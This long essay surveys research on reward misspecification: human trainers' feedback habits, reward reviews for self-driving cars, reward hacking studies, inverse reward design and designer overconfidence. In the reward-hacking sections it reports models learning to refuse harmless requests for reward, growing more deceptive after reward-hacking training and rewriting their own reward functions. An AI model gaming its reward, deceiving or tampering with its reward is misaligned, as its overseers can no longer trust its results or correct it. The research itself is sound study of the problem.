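The teachers' persistence also suggests a misunderstanding, since anyone who realised that the dog was pacing to collect praise could have stopped giving it. But the opposite view doesn't easily explain the persistence either, because someone who is trying to communicate and can see that the listener has misunderstood would normally try saying it another way.

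Knox and Stone's trainers were more flexible. The higher the agent's discount rate, the smaller the share of praise in their feedback, and at 0.99 and 1 most of them gave more blame than praise. One trainer reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Such trainers had evidently noticed something about the learner, but they may not have understood that it was adding up their rewards.

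### Or does the machine misunderstand people?

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate. Their participants had been told to train dogs or a child and had no reason to think the learner was a reward-maximising algorithm. Praise along the way may be sensible with a real child, who can work out what a parent wants. Research also suggests that people teach other people well. According to *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), people can teach each other a range of simple concepts by example almost as well as possible.

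Blame seems to work the same way. *Punishment* examines whether people see punishment as an incentive or as communication. Participants expected a punishment that carried a message but left the offender no worse off to be as effective as one that left the offender worse off.

The best argument for changing the algorithm is that it has worked. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified Sophie after the first study to accept guidance about what to do next, and in a second user study learning improved significantly on several measures. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed two algorithms that treat feedback as discrete messages and take the trainer's strategy into account, because some trainers mean something by giving no feedback. Ho and colleagues' own learners also succeeded with teachers who had not been told how the learners worked.

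A learner that interprets feedback as messages still has to guess what people mean by them. Ho and colleagues' results rule out that people use feedback purely as an incentive, but they don't establish a single alternative. A learner that takes praise to mean "that was the right move" will misread feedback from the 16 people who meant "the path is fine".

A learner that considers only the latest feedback can learn which action the trainer approves of in each place, but not what the actions are for, so the trainer has to direct every step. Knox and Stone tried to have the learner consider future rewards too by changing how the task ended. When the robot reached the water, they moved it back to the start and let its rewards keep accumulating, so finishing no longer ended the praise. In the dog example, walking the path repeatedly would earn 1 point per step, compared with an average of 0.25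 for pacing.

This change made agents with a discount rate of 0.99 about as easy to train as agents with a rate of 0. Knox and Stone then blocked the route that the successful agents had learned. Nine of the 19 agents with a rate of 0.99 found another way to the water, but none of those with a rate below 0.9 did. The method worked less well for an agent that mainly updated its estimates for nearby squares, as agents in large environments usually have to. That agent needed an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for the original agent.

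When untrained people give live feedback, there is therefore a stronger case for changing the algorithm than for correcting the teachers, at least in small tasks. This reasoning doesn't excuse the practitioners who wrote faulty rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, because they had studied reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive cycles by mistake.

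None of these experiments tested what teachers do once they know how the learner works. A researcher could tell half of the participants that the dog adds up its treats and goes wherever it can get the most, then count the positive cycles in each group. If the explanation removed most of the cycles, the participants who didn't hear it probably created them because they lacked information about the learner. If people understood the explanation but still praised every step, the cause would be a habit that an explanation can't easily change. The experiments date from 2014 and 2019 or earlier, and people who rate a chatbot's answers today may have quite different ideas about the system learning from them.

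## What do designers leave out, and what does an optimiser do with the gap?

Designers given an hour in a laboratory may make mistakes that they would avoid with more time. We can look at published reward functions and the faults developers report in their own code to see whether designers also leave out cases in serious work.

### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox and four co-authors, reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. Knox's team studied ten of the papers closely and had to write to the researchers behind nine of them, because only one fully described its reward function, discount rate, time step and conditions for ending a drive.

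The reviewers devised eight checks for reward functions. Four detect definite faults, such as scoring a crash higher than staying parked, a fault found in seven of nine reward functions. The other four raise warnings, for example when a reward function leaves out something that matters or counts the same thing twice.

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. The designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight, and penalised them for changing lanes. These terms score steps rather than outcomes, and each can hide a case the designer left out. A penalty for changing lanes makes sense on an ordinary stretch of road, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The reviewers studied ten papers closely, including eight of the 13, and none of those eight discussed whether its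 shaping was safe.

A reward function can also omit a whole concern. If it rewards progress and ignores passengers' comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly. The reviewers list other concerns a designer might forget, including fuel, wear on the vehicle, traffic law and people outside the car. But they don't count how many papers omitted each one, so the review doesn't show how common such omissions are.

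Published rewards probably also contain fewer gaps than first drafts. The reviewers saw no blatant loopholes in these papers and suggest that the designers had fixed any during trial and error.

### What a crash penalty permits

Most people find it hard to say how many points a crash should cost. The reviewers therefore worked out how much risk each reward function would accept. They looked for the probability *p* of arriving safely at which driving is exactly as good as leaving the car parked:

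G(parked) = *p* × G(arrives) + (1 − *p*) × G(crashes halfway)

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 100 points for a crash and gets nothing for staying parked. On a 10-kilometre trip, it earns 10 points if it arrives and 5 − 100 = −95 if it crashes halfway. Driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of arriving is about 0.905, or 9.5 safe trips for every crash. That is 100 kilometres per crash, including the half trip that ends in the crash.

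With a reward of 1 point per kilometre, a crash penalty of 100 points makes one crash every 100 kilometres acceptable, however long the trip. A designer who chose this penalty because it looked severe next to a single point would have considered crashes but misjudged how the points add up.

By the reviewers' rough estimate, none of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that driver has. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The calculation also ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, and the human figures include only crashes reported to the police. These limitations are minor compared with a 2,000-fold difference.

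A designer might defend a low penalty by arguing that a high one could teach a clumsy agent never to move. The reviewers reply that the designer can begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these eight checks. It also concluded that manually checking whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

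### One case in 112

Programming researchers often study mistakes by collecting faults that developers discuss online. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati et al., 2021) examined 761 posts and issues from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and GitHub, where developers share code. It identified 27 faults specific to reinforcement learning and sorted them into 11 types, none of which concerned the choice of reward.

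Nikanjam and colleagues asked 19 practitioners what was missing from their list of program faults, and three mentioned problems with defining the task, including its reward. They replied that these problems were not directly related to faults in programs. Ko and Myers made the same distinction, but applying it to reward functions excludes the mistakes that matter most.

A later taxonomy in *muPRL*, a paper on testing reinforcement learning programs, does include the reward function. Its counts add up to 112 faults, of which 35 involve rewards.

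| Fault involving the reward | Cases |
|---|---|
| Suboptimal reward function | 15 |
| Missing scaling of rewards | 7 |
| Suboptimal discount rate | 7 |
| Shaping potential not zero at the end of a run | 2 |
| Other mistakes in scaling | 2 |
| Reward given too rarely | 1 |
| Reward not defined for the entire range of behaviour | 1 |

The last row, the closest match to a missing case, contains one example. The two faults with shaping potentials are arguably missing cases too, because the designers overlooked that the final step needs special treatment. In the example of the dog on the path, the potential had to drop to 0 once the dog was indoors. Counting these two faults brings the total to only three of the 112 examples.

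This is weaker evidence against the prediction that missing cases are common than it first appears, because "suboptimal reward function" is a broad label and some of its 15 cases may be omissions. The people who sorted the faults also found the task difficult. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.667.

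A more serious problem is that developers post when they notice something wrong, usually that the agent isn't learning. An agent whose reward has a gap may learn well and earn a high return, so its designer has no reason to ask for help.

The questions people post online can differ greatly from the problems they struggle with. Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023), in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, sorted 927 Stack Overflow posts and then surveyed 65 practitioners. Only 1.6% of the posts concerned the simulated environment in which an agent learns, yet 83% of the practitioners had had trouble with it. Rewards were the most common difficulty, reported by 86%. The survey didn't cover what had gone wrong with the rewards, so it doesn't show whether designers leave cases out.

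### Why a rare gap can do constant harm

Suppose a delivery robot can take any of 1,000 routes, and one of them crosses a flower bed. The designer has forgotten about flower beds. If an ordinary program picks a route at random for each delivery, the robot tramples the flowers about once in 1,000 trips.

A learning agent that gets a higher return for faster deliveries learns to take the fastest route. If crossing the flower bed is one second faster than the best alternative, the trained robot crosses it on every trip, but if crossing takes one second longer, it never does. The same omission by the designer can therefore make all of the deliveries go wrong or none of them.

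An interpreter, the software that runs a program line by line, reaches a missing case only when some input leads there. An optimiser tries many behaviours and keeps those that earn high reward, so it can make a very rare situation routine. The closest parallel in programming is a security flaw, because an attacker also searches for inputs that the programmer didn't consider.

The harm an omission does depends on what the agent can do, how thoroughly training searches possible behaviours, and whether exploiting the omission earns more reward, not on how often designers make it.

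### Larger networks and the car that would not merge

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how the effects of a faulty reward change as the agent becomes more capable. They used simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and diabetes treatment, as well as an Atari game. For each, they wrote a true reward and one or more faulty versions, called *proxies*, for a total of nine proxies. They then trained agents on the proxies using neural networks of different sizes. The largest networks had at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

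In one simulation, the agent controls cars that are joining a motorway. The true reward is higher for shorter journeys, but the proxy measures the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway didn't have to slow down.

Suppose a designer wants shorter car journeys and rewards an optimiser for raising the average speed. If one car merges at 20 metres per second and slows 20 others to 25, the average is 24.8. If that car stops instead and the others continue at 30, the average rises to 28.6, so the optimiser earns more reward although the passengers in the stopped car never arrive. Higher speeds usually mean shorter journeys, so a designer could easily treat the two as the same thing.

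In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it dropped suddenly when the network reached a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. A designer who tested only small networks would have had no warning. The results also differed by type of fault:

| What was wrong with the proxy | Example | Proxies | True reward fell |
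|---|---|---|---|
| Right concerns, wrong weights | Penalty for lane changes too small | 4 | 1 |
| Different or missing concerns | Speed in place of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| Right measure, too small an area | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, and the other faults did harm in four of five. There were only nine proxies, and the researchers chose them, so this is only weak evidence that omissions are worse than misjudged weights. In the epidemic simulation, for example, the proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions, and larger networks imposed them before there were many visible signs of infection.

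Some of these failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment for someone with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and many patients would consider that an improvement.

The study also found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, even when training on the proxy lowered the true reward. So a designer can't show that a reward is safe by checking that good behaviour generally scores well.

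### When is it safe to leave something out?

In the same year, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe however the search proceeds. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is a policy's expected return under the true reward, and J₂ is its expected return under the proxy. If no such pair exists, increasing the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

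Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner, who may forget to mention some of the rooms.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Owner forgets the kitchen | Owner mentions only the attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If an owner wants three rooms cleaned but mentions only the attic, the reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, the reverse of what the owner wants. Forgetting just the kitchen creates some ties but never reverses the true order. As a rough rule, it is safe to leave things out if together they matter no more than the least important thing included.

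This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Under the true reward, a robot that cleans the attic half the time gets 0.5 and one that always cleans the kitchen gets 1. The proxy without the kitchen gives them 0.5 and 0, which reverses their order. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are possible, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives all policies the same value. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove this limit. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is always a proxy that loses some information and is still safe.

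Skalse and colleagues proved that designers can almost never rule out a harmful gap by simplifying carefully, but not that training will usually lead to one. They describe their definition as arguably too strict, and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, no sensible learning algorithm would settle on cleaning the attic half the time, because cleaning it every time scores higher.

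*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding test. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy, so an imperfect reward can still be acceptable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards its repair method produces are not hackable in this sense, a guarantee that the stricter definition would rarely allow.

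### Does greater ability still make things worse?

Pan and colleagues expected hacking to become more pronounced as agents grew more powerful. Recent work on language models supports them only in part.

*SpecBench* (2026) compares how well coding agents do on visible and hidden tests of the same specification. Almost all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. One likely reason the result differs from the traffic simulation is that the merging car learned only from a number. A coding model also has a written specification, and stronger models are better at inferring what its author intended. Greater ability can therefore make an optimiser better both at finding loopholes and at inferring what the designer meant.

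Training can still push models towards the gap. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and checked their answers against a more reliable judge. In several settings, the gains in reward came disproportionately from answers that the judge rejected. For example, models learned to refuse harmless requests where the reward treated two kinds of error unequally. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking in one coding environment appeared only above a certain model size, a threshold resembling Pan and colleagues' phase transitions.

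The damage may also spread beyond the task with the faulty reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models trained on reward hacking became more deceptive on five of six comparisons. In another experiment, models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks later rewrote their own reward functions, though in less than 1% of attempts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the training was artificial and that it is uncertain whether models would behave this way under natural conditions.

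### A robot that has never seen lava

If designers will always leave something out, a robot could treat the reward function as evidence of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this *inverse reward design*. They compare it to the way a listener who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". With this method, the machine does some of the interpreting that novices wrongly assume it already does.

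"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer named Alice, who is designing a robot to reach a target across dirt paths and lawns. She writes a reward for getting there quickly and avoiding grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered. A robot that maximises her reward as written may drive into it.

The method assumes that designers usually write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. Let *w\** be the true reward, *w̃* the reward Alice writes, and *M* the environment she designs for. The probability that she writes *w̃* is

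P(*w̃* | *w\**, *M*) ∝ exp(β × E[true value of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in *M*])

The number β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and the higher β is, the more likely she is to choose the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(*w\** | *w̃*, *M*) ∝ P(*w̃* | *w\**, *M*) × P(*w\**)

Suppose the robot starts out thinking that Alice is equally likely to like or dislike driving on grass. If she dislikes it, a reward for avoiding grass produces behaviour worth 10 to her, and a reward for favouring grass produces behaviour worth 8. If she likes it, the values are reversed. With β = 1 and only these two rewards to choose from, she writes the grass-avoiding reward with probability e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁸), or 88%, if she dislikes driving on grass, and 12% if she likes it. If the robot reads the grass-avoiding reward, it becomes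 88% sure that she dislikes driving on grass.

The same calculation gives a different result for lava. The environment Alice had in mind contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced identical behaviour there. She was therefore equally likely to write either one, whatever she thinks of lava, and the robot can't infer her view from the omission. If it initially assigned a 50% probability to lava being terrible, it still does, and it will go around the lava if it plans cautiously.

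Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds, where it did substantially better than taking the reward literally. It also helped when two sensors that had always matched in training began to give conflicting readings. The robot that took the reward literally relied on one sensor and went to the wrong place, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

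The method is well suited to cases the designer left out because they never came up during the design work. If an agent in Hungry-Thirsty were told that its designer had considered only nearby food, it could treat distant food the way Alice's robot treats lava. But the agent has to be told which situations the designer considered, and designers may not remember or report them accurately.

A more basic difficulty is that the formula assumes a mistake is less likely the more harm it does in the environment the designer had in mind. Systematic mistakes don't follow that rule. Five of the 30 rewards in Hungry-Thirsty failed even with food and water as close together as possible. A robot using the formula would treat such a reward as evidence that its designer wanted the resulting behaviour, and a higher β would make it more confident in that wrong conclusion.

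Research on recurring mistakes could make P(*w̃* | *w\**, *M*) more realistic. For instance, if many designers score states, a robot could treat P25's four numbers as a rough ranking of hunger and thirst, and give little weight to the behaviour that earns the highest total.

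## How sure are people that their specification is right?

A robot that uses inverse reward design needs a value for β, its designer's reliability. We could estimate it by asking designers how likely their rewards are to be right. Research on spreadsheets suggests that their answers would be much too high.

### Few wrong cells, many wrong spreadsheets

People who build spreadsheets rarely get any particular cell wrong. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) combined 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone. On average, 3.9% of cells had errors. Professional programmers make errors at a similar rate. In four large sets of industry data, mostly from code inspections, 1.9% to 3.7% of lines were wrong.

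But the figure at the bottom of a spreadsheet usually depends on many cells. If each of *N* cells has a probability *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ

With *e* = 3.9%, the chance of at least one error is 63% for 25 cells, 81% for 42 cells and 98% for 100 cells. The formula overstates the risk if errors cluster in a few people's work. Across the laboratory experiments in *What We Know; What We Think* (2008), 51% of spreadsheets contained errors, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

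Spreadsheets at work are often much larger. Panko lists 85 spreadsheets that inspectors, mostly commercial auditors, had examined for days at a time, and 94% contained errors. A similar list in Panko's *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* gives an average error rate of 5.2% of cells in audited spreadsheets.

### An expected error rate of 18%

For *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2003), Panko asked 80 business students to build a two-year income forecast for a company that sells slow cookers. Thirty-five worked alone and the rest in groups of three. Afterwards, the students estimated the probability that they had made an error.

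Participants who worked alone put the chance that their spreadsheet contained an error at 18% on average, and half of them put it at 10% or less, but 86% of their spreadsheets had errors. Groups had errors in 27% of their spreadsheets, while their members' average estimate was 13%. When Panko showed one class the results and asked who had been among the few to get it right, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

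People are *well calibrated* if the things they call 80% likely turn out to be true 80% of the time. On average, the students who worked alone thought they had an 82% chance of being right, but 14% were. They were overconfident by 68 percentage points.

An average can hide an important difference. Suppose ten people each design a reward function and estimate the probability that it is valid. The table shows two possible outcomes.

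| Stated probability | Designers | Valid rewards, outcome A | Valid rewards, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In both outcomes, the designers are 80% sure on average and six of the ten rewards are valid, so they are overconfident by 20 points. In outcome A, the designers' confidence doesn't help anyone decide which rewards to check. But in outcome B, someone who checked only the five rewards whose designers were less sure would find all four faulty ones. Psychologists use the term *discrimination* for the ability to be more confident when one is right than when one is wrong.

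### Telling people how often others fail

In a second experiment, Panko had 55 students prepare a harder version of the forecast and a bid for building a wall. Before they started, 28 of them read that 80% of earlier students had got the forecast wrong and 40% had got the bid wrong.

| Task and group | Expected chance of error, before | Expected chance of error, after | Spreadsheets with errors |
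|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, no warning | 40% | 30% | 85% |
| Forecast, warned | 60% | 52% | 68% |
| Wall, no warning | 34% | 31% | 52% |
| Wall, warned | 53% | 34% | 46% |

The warning made students almost perfectly calibrated on average. Across both tasks, the warned students expected a 56% chance of error before they started, and 57% of their spreadsheets contained an error. They were too optimistic about the forecast and too pessimistic about the wall. Panko concludes that even these students were badly overconfident, but he compares their estimates for a single spreadsheet with the percentage of students who got at least one of two spreadsheets wrong.

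But by the time they finished, the warned students' average estimate had fallen to 43%. Panko's explanation is that people feel safer after they notice and fix some errors, and they are unaware of the errors they miss. A reward designer who has just fixed an obvious fault may become more confident for the same reason.

Seven of the 28 warned students got both spreadsheets right, compared with 2 of the other 27. This difference is significant only on a one-sided test. In *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?*, Panko later called the reduction in errors minimal and cited an experiment by Justin Goo in which feedback lowered confidence somewhat but did not significantly reduce errors. So knowing the base rate probably makes people more realistic about their work without improving it much.

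The students also estimated the chance of an error in a single cell at 12.5% on average, about three times the laboratory average. At that rate, the 42-cell forecast would be wrong 99.6% of the time. The students failed to work out how small risks combine, though they did not overrate their accuracy on each cell. The practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty made a similar mistake when they gave each state a sensible score without considering the total over 200 steps.

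Appearance can also raise confidence. Panko describes a 1996 study in which people rated four spreadsheets that were either long or short and either well or badly formatted. They had much more confidence in the long, well-formatted one than in the others, although longer spreadsheets usually contain more errors.

### Does experience help?

In a 1987 study by Brown and Gould that Panko cites, nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers built three spreadsheets each. All nine made at least one error, and 63% of the spreadsheets were wrong. On average, the developers described themselves as "quite confident".

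According to Panko's 2016 review, novices make up to twice as many errors as experienced people, but error rates hardly fall after about six months. In a study of business graduate students, 24% of the 17 spreadsheets by those with at least 250 hours of experience had errors, compared with 35% of the 26 by those with little or none. These samples are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

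Experts become well calibrated when they regularly compare their predictions with detailed results. Expert bridge players, who analyse the outcome of every hand, are well calibrated about bridge. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but have no need to analyse them, and they are no better calibrated about blackjack than anyone else.

Reward designers get plenty of feedback on how much reward an agent earns, but much less on whether the best policy is the one they intended. Someone who always trains agents with food and water close together can see a hundred successes without learning whether the reward works when food and water are far apart. Years of such practice might make a designer more confident but no better calibrated.

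### Why overconfidence should reduce testing

The spreadsheet research leads to a fifth prediction, that reward designers will be more confident than their results justify and will therefore test too little. Suppose a thorough check takes two hours and finds any fault, while an undetected fault takes ten hours to repair. The check is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 20%. A designer who estimates the chance at 18% will skip the check. If the real chance is 86%, skipping it saves two hours but adds an average of 8.6 hours of repairs.

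The "therefore" is less certain than the rest, because Panko did not measure how much students tested their spreadsheets. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed researchers and found, from about 460 responses on this question, that their confidence in evaluating AI-written code was unrelated to the number of checking methods they reported (a correlation of 0.05). Their confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and how sure they were that they could do the task alone.

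This doesn't refute the prediction, because the survey counted methods of checking, not hours spent. Overconfident people may also check less, while people who check a lot may have good reason to be confident, and these two effects could cancel out.

### Confidence in goals for a household robot

After each task, Ayalew and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence that they had programmed the household robot correctly.

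| Format | Mean confidence, out of 5 | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger-action rules | 4.31 | 68% |
| Step sequence | 4.12 | 72% |
| Goals only | 4.05 | 60% |
| Full specification | 3.63 | 51% |

The average rating of 4.05 out of 5 can't be meaningfully converted into a probability, so it doesn't show whether the people who wrote goals were overconfident. Dividing 4.05 by 5 gives 81%, which would make them overconfident by 21 points, while allowing for the scale starting at 1 gives 76% and a gap of 16 points. A 4 on an agreement scale means roughly "I agree that I am confident", and one person may agree when 60% sure while another waits until 95%. If these participants chose 4 when they were 60% sure, they would be well calibrated. The "quite confident" developers in Brown and Gould's study had also averaged 4 out of 5, which is why Panko asked students for probabilities instead.

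Comparisons between the formats are safer, because participants used the same scale and the researchers assigned the formats at random. People who wrote full specifications had the lowest success rate and were significantly less confident than each of the other groups. This suggests some self-knowledge, but they may just have been reacting to an interface they found harder to use. Group averages can't separate these explanations. That would require comparing, within the same format, the confidence of people whose programs were right with that of people whose programs were wrong.

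Confidence also matched success imperfectly. People who wrote rules were significantly more confident than those who wrote goals, but the two groups' success rates did not differ significantly.

Some of the confidence in faulty programs may have been reasonable. Someone who had watched the robot succeed in one trial had some evidence that the program worked, though not enough to be sure.

### Predicting what a coding assistant will get right

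A person who asks a language model to write code also specifies a task for a machine. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people ask ChatGPT-4o to write a program and then predict how it would perform on 33 hidden tests. Each of the five possible answers stood for a range of percentages, unlike the points on an agreement scale, so the researchers could compare the predictions with the results.

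One group could start prompting immediately. A second group first filled in a short template that covered the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. A third filled in a longer template that also covered rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, unusual cases and ways to break ties.

| What participants wrote first | Predicted tests passed | Actual tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.5% | 34.7% |
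| Short template | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| Long template | 43.3% | 65.5% |

(The predictions follow from the average gaps that Onagh and Nayebi report.)

People who wrote no specification overestimated their results by 23 points, and those who completed the long template underestimated theirs by 22. Onagh and Nayebi describe this as better calibration, but the second group's error was about as large as the first's, in the opposite direction. About two thirds of the difference between the groups came from better programs and a third from lower expectations. Underconfidence is usually less harmful than overconfidence because it leads to unnecessary checks instead of undetected faults.

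Participants who were more proficient in Python were no less overconfident. If anything, they overestimated their results slightly more, though the relationship was not significant.

The hidden tests covered some rules that the task description did not specify. For example, the description of a meeting scheduler mentioned "typical working hours" without defining them. So some participants may have judged their programs correctly based on how they read the task. Similarly, a reward designer who has never thought of lava can be confident about every situation they have considered.

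The sizes of these gaps may be out of date, because current models are much more capable than ChatGPT-4o. If a model more often fills in missing requirements correctly, the same optimistic prediction will be more accurate.

### Equally sure when wrong

Designers increasingly review specifications that a model has written. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues asked 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge whether such specifications were correct. The specifications were *assertions*, lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result.

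Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong. They spent an average of 97 seconds on the incorrect assertions they missed and 123 seconds on those they caught. Neither general programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted accuracy.

Explanations did not help overall, and incomplete ones may have done harm. Average confidence was 4.25 when a comment left out part of what an assertion required and 3.99 when there was no comment. Accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, although Kaufman and colleagues do not report this second difference as significant. A designer who reads a model's fluent but incomplete explanation of a reward function might also become more confident without understanding it better.

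Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, came closer to reward design by asking people to predict what an agent might do under a formal rule. The 62 participants saw a simple game of capture the flag and a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always avoid the red agents". They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it.

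Participants chose the right answer from three options 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When a rule allowed losing plans, they were wrong more often than right. In a reward function, this kind of error matters most, because training may find the behaviour that the designer overlooked. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Those who knew formal methods were somewhat more accurate, but Siu and colleagues found them particularly overconfident.

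Asking an AI agent how sure it is may not correct the human's view. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that three coding agents, which succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks, all systematically overestimated their chances. In one example, an agent's estimate rose from 72% before it wrote any code to 78% midway through. Stronger models have since replaced these and may be better calibrated.

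People may also be happier with work that an AI system helped them produce. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), developers with AI assistants rated their satisfaction with their solutions at 3.06 on average, compared with 1.57 for those without. Only 10 of the 76 participants produced a fully correct solution. But the developers with assistants had completed more of the work, so some of their extra satisfaction was justified.

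### How to measure a reward designer's calibration

No study has measured how well calibrated people are when they write numerical reward functions. Rani and colleagues used a workload questionnaire that asks people to rate their own performance, but such a rating is not a probability. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* asked practitioners which form of help was most useful and least demanding. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), measured workload, experience and the number of attempts. The overconfidence prediction therefore rests on evidence from similar tasks.

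People also submit faulty rewards for reasons other than overconfidence. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, participant P23 submitted a reward function after pointing out a fault in it to the experimenter. Such a designer may have had serious doubts but run out of time or ideas.

Hungry-Thirsty would be a good task for measuring calibration, because researchers can determine whether each reward is valid. Before submitting, designers would state the probability that their reward is valid, first for the placements of food and water they have tried and then for all placements. Someone who gives 90% for both has probably not considered that distance could matter. Researchers could also ask designers before they start and again after they have watched an agent train, to see whether their confidence rises during the work, as it did for Panko's students.

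Designers need a reason to answer honestly. One way to give them one is to deduct (*p* − *x*)² from their payment, where *p* is their stated probability that the reward is valid and *x* is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Someone who is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 by saying so. Claiming to be 90% sure would raise the expected loss to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

A study of 30 designers could detect only a large gap. With 100 designers, the percentage of valid rewards would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. To measure discrimination as well, researchers would need several rewards from each person.

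In the closest comparisons, people who had neither a warning nor a written specification overestimated their success by 23 points in Onagh and Nayebi's study, and by 38 and 68 points in Panko's two experiments. An overestimate of 20 points or more among reward designers would support the prediction, and one below 10 would count against it.

The same experiment could show whether overconfidence makes designers test less. Researchers would tell a random half of the designers that 16 of 30 earlier practitioners had submitted a reward that failed in some placements, then count how many placements each designer checks. If the informed designers became less confident but checked no more placements than the others, overconfidence would not be what stops people from testing.

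## How do people find and repair faults in a reward function?

A designer who sees an agent misbehave knows something is wrong but not what. Studies suggest that programmers often misjudge the cause of a failure and then break working code.

### Repairing code that was not broken

In *Designing the Whyline*, Ko and Myers report on novices and experts who used Alice, a system for making 3D animations by dragging blocks of code into place. Half of the errors came from false assumptions that people made while trying to fix an earlier error.

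One participant, called Ellen, was building a Pac-Man game and wanted Pac-Man to shrink when the ghost touched him. In her test he stayed the same size. The code was following a rule she had written, which stopped him from shrinking once he had eaten the big dot, and he had just eaten it. She had either not noticed him eat the dot or forgotten the rule. Her tool traced the cause for her, but without it she might have looked for a fault that did not exist.

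Ko writes in *Debugging by Asking Questions About Program Output* that developers usually form several false explanations before they reach the right one, and that each takes considerable time to investigate. They are better at recognising wrong behaviour than at identifying its cause. Similarly, a reward designer can easily see that a car has stopped on the slip road but will find it hard to tell which term in the reward made it stop.

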